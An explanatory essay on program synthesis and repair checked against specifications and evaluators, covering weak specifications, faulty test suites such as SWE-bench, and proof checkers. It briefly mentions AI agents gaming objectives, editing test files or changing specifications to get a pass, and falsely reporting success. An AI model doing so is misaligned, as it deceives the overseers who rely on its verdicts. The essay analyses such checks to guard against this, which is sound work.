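# Program synthesis and repair against a specification and an evaluator: how far they make AI outputs checkable

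## The protocol and the argument for it

Program synthesis means automatically constructing a program from a statement of what it must do, and program repair means automatically correcting a program that does not satisfy such a statement. Both fields are decades older than today's language models, which have given them a new use. AI agents now produce code faster than people can review it (Philipp, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, 2026), and they may make mistakes or game their objectives. If a machine can check each program against a precise statement of its task, people may be able to rely on the program without trusting whatever wrote it.

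The arrangement has few parts. A *specification* is a statement of what the program must do, precise enough for a machine to check. An *evaluator* is a procedure that takes a program and returns a verdict, pass or fail, sometimes with a report of what failed. The *generator* is the system that proposes programs, nowadays usually a language model or an agent built on one. A *candidate* is a program that the generator has proposed and the user has not yet accepted. The protocol runs like this:

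1. The user supplies a specification and an evaluator.
2. The generator receives the specification and submits a candidate.
3. The evaluator runs on the candidate and returns a verdict.
4. If the verdict is a pass, the user accepts the candidate. If it is a fail, nobody uses the candidate, and the generator may try again until the budget of time or money runs out.

A small case will serve throughout: a function f that takes two whole numbers and returns the larger. Polgreen, in *Making The Most Out Of Large Language Models For Program Synthesis*, a set of lecture slides, specifies it with three conditions that must hold for every x and y:

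- f(x, y) ≥ x
- f(x, y) ≥ y
- f(x, y) = x or f(x, y) = y

These conditions describe the answer but not how to compute it. Suppose the generator submits a program that always returns x. On the input x = 1, y = 2, it returns 1, which violates the second condition. An input on which a candidate violates the specification is called a *counterexample*.

The protocol comes in two forms. In the whole-program form, the generator writes a complete program from the specification. In the repair form, the generator receives a failing program and the evaluator's report, and proposes one change, called a *repair step*. Given the program that always returns x and the counterexample (1, 2), a good repair step would add a comparison and return y when y is larger. Repair suits large software, where a fault may be in a few lines and the rest should stay as it is. In both forms, the evaluator judges the entire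 resulting program, not just the change.

In practice the forms overlap. Polgreen describes a "prompt and verify" loop, in which a language model guesses a program, a verifier checks it, and a failure leads to another prompt. If that prompt includes the failed program and its counterexample, the model is effectively repairing the program.

### Sound and complete evaluators

An evaluator is *sound* for a specification if it has no *false positives*, which are programs that it passes even though they violate the specification. It is *complete* if it has no *false negatives*, which are programs that it rejects even though they meet the specification.

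One evaluator runs f on three inputs, (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 4), and compares the answers with 3, 5 and 4. It is unsound because it passes the program that always returns x, which is a false positive. An evaluator that accepts only the text "if x ≥ y then x, else y" is sound, since that program is correct. But it is incomplete, because it rejects "if x < y then y, else x", which is equally correct.

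Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because an evaluator that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. On a small enough problem, an evaluator can have both. If x and y each range from 0 to 255, there are 65,536 possible inputs, and an evaluator can try them all. Its verdict is then correct, provided that every run finishes and the program always gives the same answer for the same input.

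Soundness is always relative to a specification. Without the third condition above, the specification would be too weak to rule out a program that returns |x| + |y|. A sound evaluator could then pass that program, and a complete one would have to.

A false positive is also worse than a false negative, because it puts a wrong program into use certified as correct, while a false negative only wastes an attempt. Philipp builds this asymmetry into a system in which AI agents write formally verified checking software. A checker there may reject a correct proof, and a verdict of "not certified" implies nothing either way.

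### From Church's problem to language models

Alonzo Church posed the founding problem at a summer institute on symbolic logic in 1957, in a text later printed as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis* (1960). Given a requirement stated in a suitable logic, the task is to find equations "representing a circuit that satisfies the given requirement", or to determine that no such circuit exists, as Drucker and Rabinovich quote him in *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025). They also give a general form, in which the task is to find a program P for a specification S(I, O) relating inputs to outputs, such that S(I, P(I)) holds for every input I.

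Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 for circuits with finite memory. Their method turns the requirement into an infinite game. One player supplies input symbols one at a time, and the other must answer each with an output symbol before seeing the next. A winning strategy for the output player is the circuit. If that player has no winning strategy, no circuit meets the requirement, and the algorithm detects this too.

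The first programs in something like a modern programming language came the same year, out of theorem proving. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, separated the program from the test of its result, and remarked that the test is often much easier to construct. He went further and suggested that a problem is not well defined until someone has provided an effective test for its solution. For sorting a list, the test is a relation R(x, y), true when y is a sorted version of x. From that one relation Green derived four tasks for QA3, his theorem prover:

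| Task | Question for the theorem prover |
|---|---|
| Checking | Does R(a, b) hold for two given lists a and b? |
| Simulation | Is there a y such that R(a, y) holds for a given list a? |
| Verifying | Does R(x, g(x)) hold for every x, where g is a given program? |
| Program writing | Is there, for every x, a y such that R(x, y) holds? |

In the protocol, the generator writes the program and the evaluator verifies it. If the evaluator rejects the program, it should give a counterexample. QA3 built its answers by constructive proof. To prove that a suitable y exists for every x, it had to assemble an expression that computes y from x, and that expression was the program.

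QA3 wrote a program that takes a pair of numbers and puts the smaller first, a case close to the running example. It could not, in reasonable time, write a program that sorts whole lists, although Green had found a correct proof himself. It succeeded only after the axioms were reformulated.

In *PROW*, Waldinger and Lee (1969) reported a similar system that turned a specification in formal logic into a LISP program. They claimed that its programs "are free from logical errors and do not have to be debugged". Green made the same claim for his method. In both cases the assurance came from how the system built the program, so a user had to trust the theorem prover and the axioms behind it. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, a proposal from SRI, where Green worked, later attributed the meagre results of the early work to weak theorem provers and the unnatural language in which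 users had to state their problems.

Another line of work removed the need to trust a program's author. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered an operating system that must run code from a stranger. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and the stranger supplies the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula explained that the recipient has to trust only the soundness of its own policy and the implementation of one simple algorithm for validating proofs. Tampering with the code or the proof will usually cause the validation to fail, and if the altered package still validates, the altered code is also safe. This scheme already has the structure of the modern protocol, but it guarantees only safety, for instance that a program reads only permitted memory, and not that the program is useful.

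Language models widened the range of what one can ask the generator for. Polgreen notes that classical synthesizers that enumerate programs are far from able to turn a description in ordinary English into a formal model of a system, unless a user gives them serious guidance. On narrow, fully formal problems, the early models were weaker. GPT-3.5 on its own solved fewer than the classical solver cvc5, though that result is now of historical interest.

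Language models also removed the guarantee that QA3 provided by deriving its programs from proofs. A language model's program is text that resembles correct programs, and any part of it may be wrong, so all the assurance has to come from a separate evaluator. QA3 could reach a "yes" only through its proof procedure, but an agent built on a language model can often do more than submit a program. It may be able to edit files, run commands and report success, and its training may have rewarded a passing verdict.

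### The four premises

The case for relying on a passing program rests on four premises:

1. The specification captures what the user wants: any program that meets it is one the user would be content to run.
2. The evaluator is sound for that specification.
3. The generator can affect the verdict only through the program it submits.
4. The search finds a passing program within the budget.

Suppose a user has a program that passed the protocol. By premise 3, the pass reflects the evaluator's check of that program rather than, say, an agent's edit to the test files. By premise 2, the program meets the specification, and by premise 1, the user would be content to run it. This argument doesn't depend on the generator's skill, training or aims, so the conclusion would be the same if the generator were a theorem prover, a careful language model, a hostile one or a device that emits random characters.

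This strong conclusion requires strong premises. Soundness covers every program the generator could submit, including one a capable adversary chose because it is hard to judge. An evaluator that is right about nearly all the programs human programmers write could still be unsound.

Premise 4 differs from the other three in that its failure alone cannot give the user a wrong program. The user just pays for computing time and gets no program. A poor generator, an incomplete evaluator and an overly strict specification all do only this kind of damage. Suppose a user writes ">" instead of "≥" in the first two conditions of the running example. The function must now return a number greater than both x and y that is also equal to one of them. No program can do that, so none will pass a sound evaluator, and the search will run until the budget is spent. The user may not learn why, since an exhausted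 budget does not prove that no program exists. Unlike Church's problem, the protocol does not require such a proof.

Someone who doesn't trust the generator still has to trust the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the evaluator's verdict to be valid. In Philipp's system, a human supports premise 1 by stating the intent and reviewing each specification. For premise 2, the system accepts a claim only if it passes a checker that has its own machine-checked proof of soundness. For premise 3, the environment blocks attempts by the implementing agents to change a specification after review, and a separate agent re-runs every check from a clean state. AI agents write all the code and proofs, and no human reviews them. The trusted base consists of a small proof-checking kernel, compilers, the programs that read input files and print verdicts, the tools that guard the specifications,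 and the human review. This list is longer than Necula's, but a reader can inspect each item, which nobody can yet do with a language model's motives.

### Checking and finding

The protocol is worth using only if checking a program takes less work than writing one. It often takes far less, and the form of the problem suggests why. Polgreen writes synthesis as ∃P ∀x σ(P, x), meaning that there is a program P for which the specification σ holds on every input x. Given a candidate P*, the checker only has to look for an input x for which σ(P*, x) is false. If the program takes two inputs, each from 0 to 255, this requires at most 65,536 runs. There are 256^65,536 different functions from such pairs to a number between 0 and 255, a figure with about 158,000 digits. No sensible generator searches that space blindly, but even a much better search can take far more work than the check.

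The evaluator can also require the producer to help with checking. In proof-carrying code, the producer finds the proof, which is the hard part, and does so only once. The recipient then checks the proof step by step with a short, fast algorithm.

This tendency has exceptions. Philipp points to an important one in automated solvers, which security analysts use to look for attacks. If a solver reports that a logical formula has a solution, it can print the solution, and anyone can try it. If it reports that there is no solution (no attack path exists, say) or that a given solution is the best possible, there is nothing to try. For example, no assignment of true or false to a and b satisfies all four of the conditions "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". A reader can confirm this by trying all four combinations of values, but nobody can try every combination for thousands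 of variables.

The remedy is a certificate, a record of reasoning that a checker can follow without searching. Here it needs two steps. The first two conditions together imply that a is true. If a is true, the third condition implies that b is true and the fourth implies that b is false, which is a contradiction. Checking again takes little computation, but only because the solver has done the extra work of recording its reasoning in a format that someone had to design, and Philipp found that existing formats did not cover parts of modern solvers.

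No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever return an answer. So when a specification requires an answer, an evaluator that always finishes cannot be both sound and complete for all programs. Even a short program can be harder to check than to write. A programmer can write a recursive sorting function in a few lines, but Green's theorem prover needed an induction axiom that the user had carefully fitted to that function to verify one.

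## Specifications and what they leave out

Premise 1 holds only if the user would be content with every program that meets the specification, including programs nobody imagined while writing it. How likely that is depends partly on the form of the specification.

### Forms of specification

The simplest form of specification is a set of input-output examples. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, one example is that [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3]. Anyone who knows what they want can write examples, and an example can settle a detail that an English description leaves open. In *Expecto*, Lee and Heo (2026) discuss a programming puzzle about placing a bomb on a grid, in which the reader has to know whether rows and columns count from 0 or 1. One example has (1, 1) as the only cell of a one-by-one grid, which shows that they count from 1. But examples don't constrain what a program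 does with any other input, so a program that stores the listed answers and returns an empty list for everything else satisfies every example.

A *reference program* is a second program whose output the candidate must match. It fixes the answer for every input, which suits tasks with an exact published standard. *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024) reports a check of this kind, in which a verifier compared a widely available library's code for SHA-1 and SHA-2 with executable specifications of the same functions. These functions reduce a file to a short fingerprint. Somebody must already have written a correct program, though, because a candidate that reproduces the reference's bugs will pass. A reference program also accepts only one answer, even when several are correct. If two routes are equally short and the reference returns one of them, a route planner that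 returns the other fails.

Preconditions and postconditions avoid both problems. A *precondition* is a condition on the input, and a *postcondition* is a condition the output must meet whenever the input meets the precondition. The three conditions on f, the function that returns the larger of two numbers, are postconditions, and f has no precondition. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers write preconditions as "requires" clauses and postconditions as "ensures" clauses next to the code. A single clause can cover infinitely many inputs and still allow several acceptable answers. However, these clauses relate a run's input to its output, so they are a poor fit for programs that should never stop, such as a lift controller.

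Temporal logic is made for such programs. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually", which apply to the whole sequence of states a system passes through. One requirement on the lift might be that whenever someone presses a button, the lift eventually reaches that floor. A controller that visits every floor in turn forever, whether or not anyone has called, meets this requirement. So does one that takes a year to arrive, because "eventually" sets no deadline. The lack of a deadline also means that no test of finite length can show a violation.

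The last form is a numerical score to maximise. It suits tasks where nobody knows the best achievable result, such as making a program faster. A score ranks programs but doesn't determine which of them is good enough, so the user must also choose a threshold. It can also rank them badly. If the score for sorting is the share of neighbouring pairs in the output that are in the right order, a program that turns any list into a thousand zeros scores 100%, while one that sorts a thousand different numbers correctly except for one swapped pair of neighbours scores slightly less.

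### Three attempts at specifying a sort

Postconditions seem the natural way to specify sorting. The output must be in order, meaning that no item is larger than the next one, and it must be a rearrangement of the input, meaning that every value occurs as often in the output as in the input. If the specification requires only order, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. Also requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules out that program, but not one that returns a list of zeros of the right length. The rearrangement condition rules out both programs and makes the length condition redundant.

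| Program | In order | In order, same length | In order, a rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty list | meets it | violates it | violates it |
| Returns a zero for every item | meets it | meets it | violates it |
| Returns the input unchanged | violates it | violates it | violates it |
| Sorts the list | meets it | meets it | meets it |

A specification is *vacuous* if it is so weak that a useless program satisfies it. The first two attempts are vacuous. The extreme case is the postcondition "true", which every output meets.

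A specification is *incomplete* if it allows some program that the user would reject. Every vacuous specification is incomplete, but an incomplete one can be nearly right. For example, a specification for sorting might require the output to be in order, have the same length as the input and contain the same values. Any program that meets this specification correctly sorts every list without repeated values. But it may still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 3], which is in order, has three items and contains the values 1 and 3. A quick reader could easily miss this gap, and so could a set of tests without repeated values.

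A specification is *unsatisfiable* if no program meets it. For example, if the output must be a rearrangement of the input and each item must be strictly smaller than the next, no output is acceptable for [2, 2].

If a precondition contradicts itself, no input can meet it, so the postcondition never applies and every program satisfies the specification. A precondition that is too narrow has the same effect for the inputs it excludes. For example, if it requires a list without repeats, a program can do anything with [3, 1, 3] and still satisfy the specification.

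Even the third attempt concerns only the output, and leaves out running time, memory and whatever else the program does along the way.

### Measuring the strength of a specification

A verifier can't detect these weaknesses by itself. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why by treating the program as the set P of input-output pairs it produces, and the specification as the set S of pairs it allows. Verification establishes that P lies inside S, but not how much else S contains. With the postcondition "true", S contains every pair.

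Their example is a program that returns the largest item of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A first specification has the precondition that the array is not empty and the postcondition that the result is at least as large as every item. The program passes verification, but the specification would also allow a result of 100 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and it doesn't constrain the result for empty arrays.

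To measure such gaps, Huang and colleagues use negative tests, which are input-output pairs that the program cannot produce. A language model generates inputs, the program runs on them, and the model then generates plausible wrong outputs. Three tests pair the array above, for which the correct answer is 5, with 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A fourth pairs the empty array with 99. The strength of a specification is the share of these pairs that it rejects. The first specification rejects only the 3, so it scores 1/4. A version that also requires the result to be an item of any non-empty array scores 3/4, because it still accepts 99 for the empty array.

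SpecRL uses this score to train language models. The model receives a Dafny program without its specification and has to write the specification, along with the hints that the verifier needs. It earns 0.05 for output that contains usable code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, another 0.30 if it passes verification, and up to 0.50 more for the share of negative tests that the specification rejects. This numerical score had a flaw of the kind described above, because a vacuous specification that verifies would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification earns 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore gave zero reward to blatant cases such as the postcondition "true" or the precondition "false".

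They built 58,256 negative tests for 5,002 programs for about $250. On 232 long programs kept out of training, specifications written by a 7-billion-parameter model in a single attempt rejected 24.3% of the negative tests, up from 18.2% before this training. Those from GPT-5.1, a much larger general model, rejected 19.6%. The gains reported in the abstract, 50% in verification and 26% in strength, are relative and are for the best of eight attempts. The trained model's best-of-eight specifications still let through 73% of the wrong answers in these tests.

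A high rejection rate isn't enough either. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification from a smaller model's training, its rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer of its programs passed verification than before any reinforcement learning. A specification that rejects everything would score perfectly on negative tests, so the measure is useful only for specifications that also allow what the program does.

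The method also exposed a weak specification in the dataset. One program searches a list for a named item and reports whether the search succeeded. The reference specification required only that the item be in the list if the program reports success, so a program that always reports failure satisfies it. The reference specification rejected 2 of 8 negative tests, while the trained model's specification rejected all 8.

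Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, alter the program instead of its outputs. If a specification captures what a program does, it should no longer hold after someone changes the program's behaviour. Their measure is

strength = (altered programs that the specification rejects) / (all altered programs).

For a sorting program, one alteration might reverse a comparison, so that the list comes out in descending order, and another might drop the last item. A specification that only requires ascending order rejects the first but not the second, so it scores 1/2. SpecSyn would then prompt a language model with the surviving program for a new clause that captures the difference, and a good one would require the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

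SpecSyn works on C programs. Other researchers designed 188 ways of altering a program to test compilers, and SpecSyn uses all but the 35 that never change behaviour. It also discards any altered program that compiles to machine code identical to the original's. The loop stops when the specification rejects at least 75% of the altered programs, or after five rounds.

Ma and colleagues tested SpecSyn on 50 source files averaging 456 lines. Three doctoral students had written and cross-checked specifications for most of the files. Using GPT-5, SpecSyn generated specifications that covered 75.9% of the clauses written by the students or taken from earlier work. Without its refinement loop, it covered 63.3%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same model and able to call the verifier, covered 68.1%. A second experiment tested whether the specifications were strong enough to prove particular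 properties of real programs. SpecSyn's were strong enough for 1,022 of 1,421 properties, and Codex's for 883.

SpecSyn counts an altered program as rejected when the verifier fails to prove that it meets the specification. Verifiers sometimes fail to prove things that are true, so this measure may overstate how strong the specification is.

A deeper problem is that both methods take the existing program as the standard, so they measure how closely a specification fits the code, regardless of what the user wanted. If the code has a bug, a specification that requires the bug scores highest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't recover an intention that is absent from the code. It can still help a user who already trusts a program and wants a specification for its replacement.

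### Specifications written by a language model

New software has no existing program to compare against, only a description in English. If a language model turns that description into a specification and then also writes the program, the evaluator checks one of the model's outputs against another.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), an early response to this, produces code, a formal specification and an English description, and accepts the result only if all three are consistent with one another. A verifier can compare the code with the specification, but the system relies on language models to check the description. They restate the specification in English and then judge whether the restatement matches the original request. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) adopted this step in *VeriEquivBench* and report that such judgments have high error rates.

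Zeng and colleagues compared code and specification more strictly by using the verifier in both directions. As usual, the verifier checks that the program meets the specification. It also tries to prove that any output meeting the specification equals the program's output. Suppose the only postcondition for the larger of two numbers a and b is that the result is at least a. For a = 1 and b = 2, the number 1 meets this postcondition but the program returns 2, so the proof fails, which shows that the specification is too weak. With all three conditions from the running example, the proof would succeed. Unlike negative tests, this check covers every input, but it can succeed only when the specification allows exactly one output for each input.

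Zeng and colleagues applied it to 50 specifications that experts had written for an earlier dataset. Clover's creators had already found that 10% were wrong, and Zeng and colleagues found problems in another nine examples, either in the specification or in the code. That would make 14 faulty examples out of 50, but the one they print in the main text may not be a real fault. It lacks a clause requiring an array to keep its length, and arrays in Dafny can't change length anyway. On three larger datasets, the verifier could prove the match for 61% of examples in Clover's own, and for 76% and 43% in the other two. These figures are lower bounds on the share of specifications that are tight, because a verifier may fail to find a proof that exists.

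When asked to write both the program and the specification for new algorithmic problems, GPT-5 produced a pair that provably matched in only 2.65% of cases, with four attempts at each problem. That was the best rate among the three leading models tested, all from 2025, and newer models may do much better. But many of the matching pairs solved a simplified version of the problem, so the proof was valid and the user would still have received the wrong program.

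Checking code against a specification can't catch a misreading that both share. Suppose a user asks for "the larger of two numbers" and means the one larger in absolute value, so the answer for −5 and 3 should be −5. A model that misses this writes the ordinary specification and the ordinary program, and the verifier confirms that they match in both directions. If the model then translates the specification back into English, the user reads "returns the larger of two numbers" and agrees. Using different models for the different steps, as Zeng and colleagues did, helps when their mistakes differ, but two models can easily read an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Exposing the error would take information from the user that didn't pass through a model, such as the example f(−5, 3) = −5.

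Lee and Heo's system, Expecto, uses such examples. It turns an English description into a formal specification by first outlining named but undefined parts, then defining them one by one. After each step, an automated solver checks whether the unfinished specification can still agree with the user's examples. In the grid puzzle, a definition that counts cells from 0 fails as soon as the solver tries the example with the cell (1, 1). Without examples, Expecto checks only that the specification allows at least one input-output pair and rejects at least one. This catches contradictions and the postcondition "true", but "the output is in order" would pass, because it rejects [2, 1].

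Lee and Heo tested Expecto with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model by current standards, on two sets of programming problems and on real bugs in Java software. For the programming problems, they made wrong answers by shuffling the correct ones between inputs, and counted a specification as good only if it rejected more than half of them. For the Java bugs, a good specification had to accept every passing test and catch the bug in at least one failing test.

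| Test set | Specifications | Good | Too weak | Too strict | Neither accepts the right nor rejects the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (basic problems) | 164 | 103 | 42 | 15 | 4 |
| APPS (competition problems) | 127 | 59 | 51 | 11 | 6 |
| Defects4J (real Java bugs) | 501 | 42 | 401 | 24 | 34 |

Most of the errors are specifications that are too weak, and Expecto's design favours this. It starts from a specification that allows everything and adds constraints, and the examples that users supply nearly always show correct behaviour, which can reveal only that a specification is too strict. A weak specification is also the more dangerous kind, because it lets wrong programs through. On the real bugs, 80% of the specifications accepted all the correct behaviour and missed the bug. A few examples of wrong answers from the user would address this directly. (Readers of these papers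 should note that Huang and colleagues call a specification "complete" if it is strong enough to exclude wrong behaviour, whereas Lee and Heo call it "sound".)

The remaining safeguard is the user's reading of the specification. Lee and Heo designed Expecto's specification language so that users could easily check whether a specification matches their intentions, but they did not test this with users. Zeng and colleagues propose showing the user a translation into English, but in their experiments they used a language model in place of the user. Ma and colleagues asked 17 students trained in the specification language to rate how well different specifications captured what 14 functions were meant to do. On a scale of 1 to 5, the human-written reference specifications averaged 3.95, SpecSyn's averaged 4.07, and those from SpecGen, an older tool, averaged 3.92. None of the differences was statistically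 significant. Yet across the full set of files, SpecGen's specifications covered only about 60% of the reference clauses. The comparison is rough because the 14 functions may have been easier than the rest, but it suggests that trained readers notice a poor specification more readily than a missing clause.

### When the specification is a public standard

Cryptography should be a favourable case for premise 1. Public standards define the algorithms exactly, so nobody has to guess what the user wants. Large proofs also need a specification for each internal component, but errors in these do little harm, because if a component's specification is too weak, the proof of whatever depends on it fails. A language model can therefore write the internal specifications without anyone having to trust it, and people can concentrate on the top-level specification.

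*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a system built this way. Given the top-level specifications and a trusted library of mathematical facts, CryptoProver wrote all the internal specifications and proofs for curve25519-dalek, a library used in the messaging app Signal. The work took 11.4 hours and cost $467, and the library's executable code did not change. The assurance still depends on the top-level specifications, the trusted facts and what the proof covers.

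That boundary is central to a dispute about libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen promoted libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that verification did not catch in libcrux and a related library.

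Nine of them were in code that nobody had verified. One caused real decryption failures in Signal. Another could make the software reuse a number that must never repeat, and a third was a missing check that the standard requires. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), a security advisory that predates Kobeissi's paper, shows how such code can undermine verified code. On some processors, libcrux replaced a missing hardware instruction with unverified code that computed wrong results. This corrupted the library's fingerprints of data and led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

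Replying for Cryspen on 12 February, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that the recent bugs were in unverified code, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He also pointed to HACL*, an older library he had helped build, which has 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect the library to particular platforms. On this record, verification removed bugs from the large verified part, and the remaining bugs were mostly in the small unverified part.

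But Kobeissi places the other four vulnerabilities inside the verified specifications and proofs. One concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's firm, found that the specification of a decompression step was wrong and disagreed with the code, so it should have been impossible to prove that the code met the specification. However, the build process assumed the module's proofs without checking them, while the project's status page listed the module as verified. The error had gone unnoticed since August 2024, about eighteen months.

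Bhargavan's statement and this finding can both be true, since the error was in the specification and the running code may have been right. The distinction is of little use to users, because "verified" was supposed to mean that someone had checked the code against a correct specification, and here there were problems with both the check and the specification. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and reports that the two projects differed greatly in how clearly they documented what they had proved and in whether they re-ran their proofs automatically. Re-running the proof would have revealed that something was wrong in the case of the ML-KEM error, even to someone who had never read the standard.

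## Tests and proof checkers as evaluators

Premise 2 requires an evaluator that never passes a program that violates the specification. People mostly use one of four kinds: a test suite, a reference program, a solver-based verifier or a proof checker. They differ in what a pass guarantees, how they go wrong and how much the user has to trust.

### Tests and reference programs

A test suite runs a program on a fixed list of inputs and compares the results with expected answers. A pass guarantees only that the program gave those answers on those inputs, on that machine and in that run, although randomly chosen tests can support a statistical estimate of how it behaves on other inputs.

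A test suite is nearly always unsound for a specification that covers every input. It can still be complete, meaning that no correct program fails, if every expected answer is the only right one. Tests wrongly reject programs when they require more than the specification does, for instance by calling an internal function by a name that the specification doesn't give.

A reference program saves the user from writing expected answers by hand. But a pass still covers only the inputs someone tried, unless a verifier proves that the tested program agrees with the reference on all inputs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a case where the reference is a verified program. FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular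 reply. It includes two programs for checking these proofs, a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. A theorem guarantees that the Lean program accepts only the statements it should. The evidence for the C++ program is that it agreed with the Lean program on every test proof. That comparison would probably expose an ordinary bug, but a forger would search for a proof on which the two programs disagree, and their agreement on the test proofs doesn't rule one out.

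### How often tests are wrong

SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks for coding agents, lets researchers measure errors in both directions. Each task gives the agent a real software project and a written report of a problem in it. The evaluator then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. The project's developers wrote most of these tests to accompany their own fix, not to judge other fixes to the same problem.

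In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened for fairness. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The developers' fix introduced that name and the problem report doesn't mention it, so an agent could pass only by guessing it. Other tests check for features that the problem reports didn't ask for.

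At least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, are therefore faulty. The 59.4% rate doesn't carry over to the tasks OpenAI left out, because the audit selected tasks that models failed, and tests that reject correct solutions are one reason models fail. The audit also missed most of the tests that accept bad fixes, because those tests make tasks look easy and the audit skipped the easy tasks.

In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, were broken. This percentage can't be used as the rate at which tests accept incorrect solutions, because a task can also be broken if its tests reject correct ones.

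METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied wrong acceptances by tests in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. After adjusting for the maintainers' own strictness, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. It measured that strictness by having them also review human-written fixes that the projects had merged, of which they approved only 68%.

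Only some of these patches were false positives in the strict sense. Those patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others worked but were badly written. For these, premise 1 failed, because the maintainers wanted readable code and no test of behaviour can check for that. The result is better evidence about the tests than about what current agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would.

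Together, the audit and the review show that a test suite can be too strict and too lenient at the same time, and the leniency lets wrong programs into use.

### Why no evaluator settles every case

More tests would catch more bad patches, but there is a limit to what any evaluator can do. A property of programs is *behavioural* if it depends only on what a program returns for each input, including whether it returns at all, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property.

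The running example is enough to show why. Suppose an algorithm D could decide whether a program returns the larger of two numbers on every input. Take any other program H, and write a program g that does the following with x and y:

1. Run H, and ignore whatever it returns.
2. Return the larger of x and y.

If H finishes, g is a correct program. If H runs forever, g never reaches its second step, so it is incorrect. We could therefore use D's verdict on g to tell whether H finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so D can't exist.

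Dropping the requirement that the program finish doesn't help. If the property is only that the program never returns a wrong answer, we can change the second step of g to return a wrong answer. Then g has the property exactly when H runs forever, so a decider for the property would again solve Turing's problem.

Every evaluator for such a property must therefore pass some wrong programs, reject some correct ones or sometimes fail to answer. A sound evaluator never passes a wrong program, so it must reject some correct ones or give no verdict on them. Either way, those programs don't go into use, because the protocol requires a pass. The theorem rules out an evaluator that judges every program correctly, but it doesn't make any particular program impossible to judge. It also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete".

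Solver-based verifiers, such as Dafny and Verus (for Rust programs), make this trade-off. The verifier turns the program and its specification into logical formulas, and an automated solver searches for a counterexample. Take the candidate "if x ≥ y then x, else y". For the first branch, the solver looks for numbers with x ≥ y for which the result x violates one of the three conditions. That would require x < x, x < y, or an x that equals neither x nor y, all of which are impossible when x ≥ y. The second branch has no counterexample for similar reasons, so the program passes.

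A pass from such a verifier means much more than a pass from a test suite, since it covers every input that meets the precondition. But the verifier also rejects many correct programs. If a program contains a loop, the programmer usually has to supply an invariant, a condition that stays true each time the loop repeats. If the invariant is missing or too weak, the verifier will reject the loop even if it is correct. Solvers can also run out of time. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, reports that the solver Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but that minor edits to the code broke proofs about whole programs.

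The user also has to trust the solver and the translation into formulas. Solvers are large, heavily optimised programs that can have bugs. *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, by the verification-tool company TBTL, describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a widely used solver. The error could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs, so programs could have been wrongly accepted.

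### Checking a supplied proof

A proof checker works like the recipient in proof-carrying code. The generator supplies a formal proof with its program, and the checker only confirms that every step follows from earlier steps or from an axiom. A formal proof is finite, and each step must fit one of a fixed list of rules, so the check always ends in a yes or a no.

This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, which is about deciding how a program behaves. A proof checker only has to decide whether a text is a valid proof that the program is correct, and an algorithm can do that.

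In any sound proof system, some correct programs have no proof of correctness. Suppose instead that every program that never returns a wrong answer had a proof of that fact. An algorithm could then alternate between searching all possible texts for a valid proof and running the program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, looking for a wrong answer. One of the searches would have to succeed, so the algorithm would decide whether the program ever returns a wrong answer, which Rice's theorem rules out. This seldom matters in practice, because people who write a program usually have a reason to think it works, and a formal proof is that reason spelled out in full.

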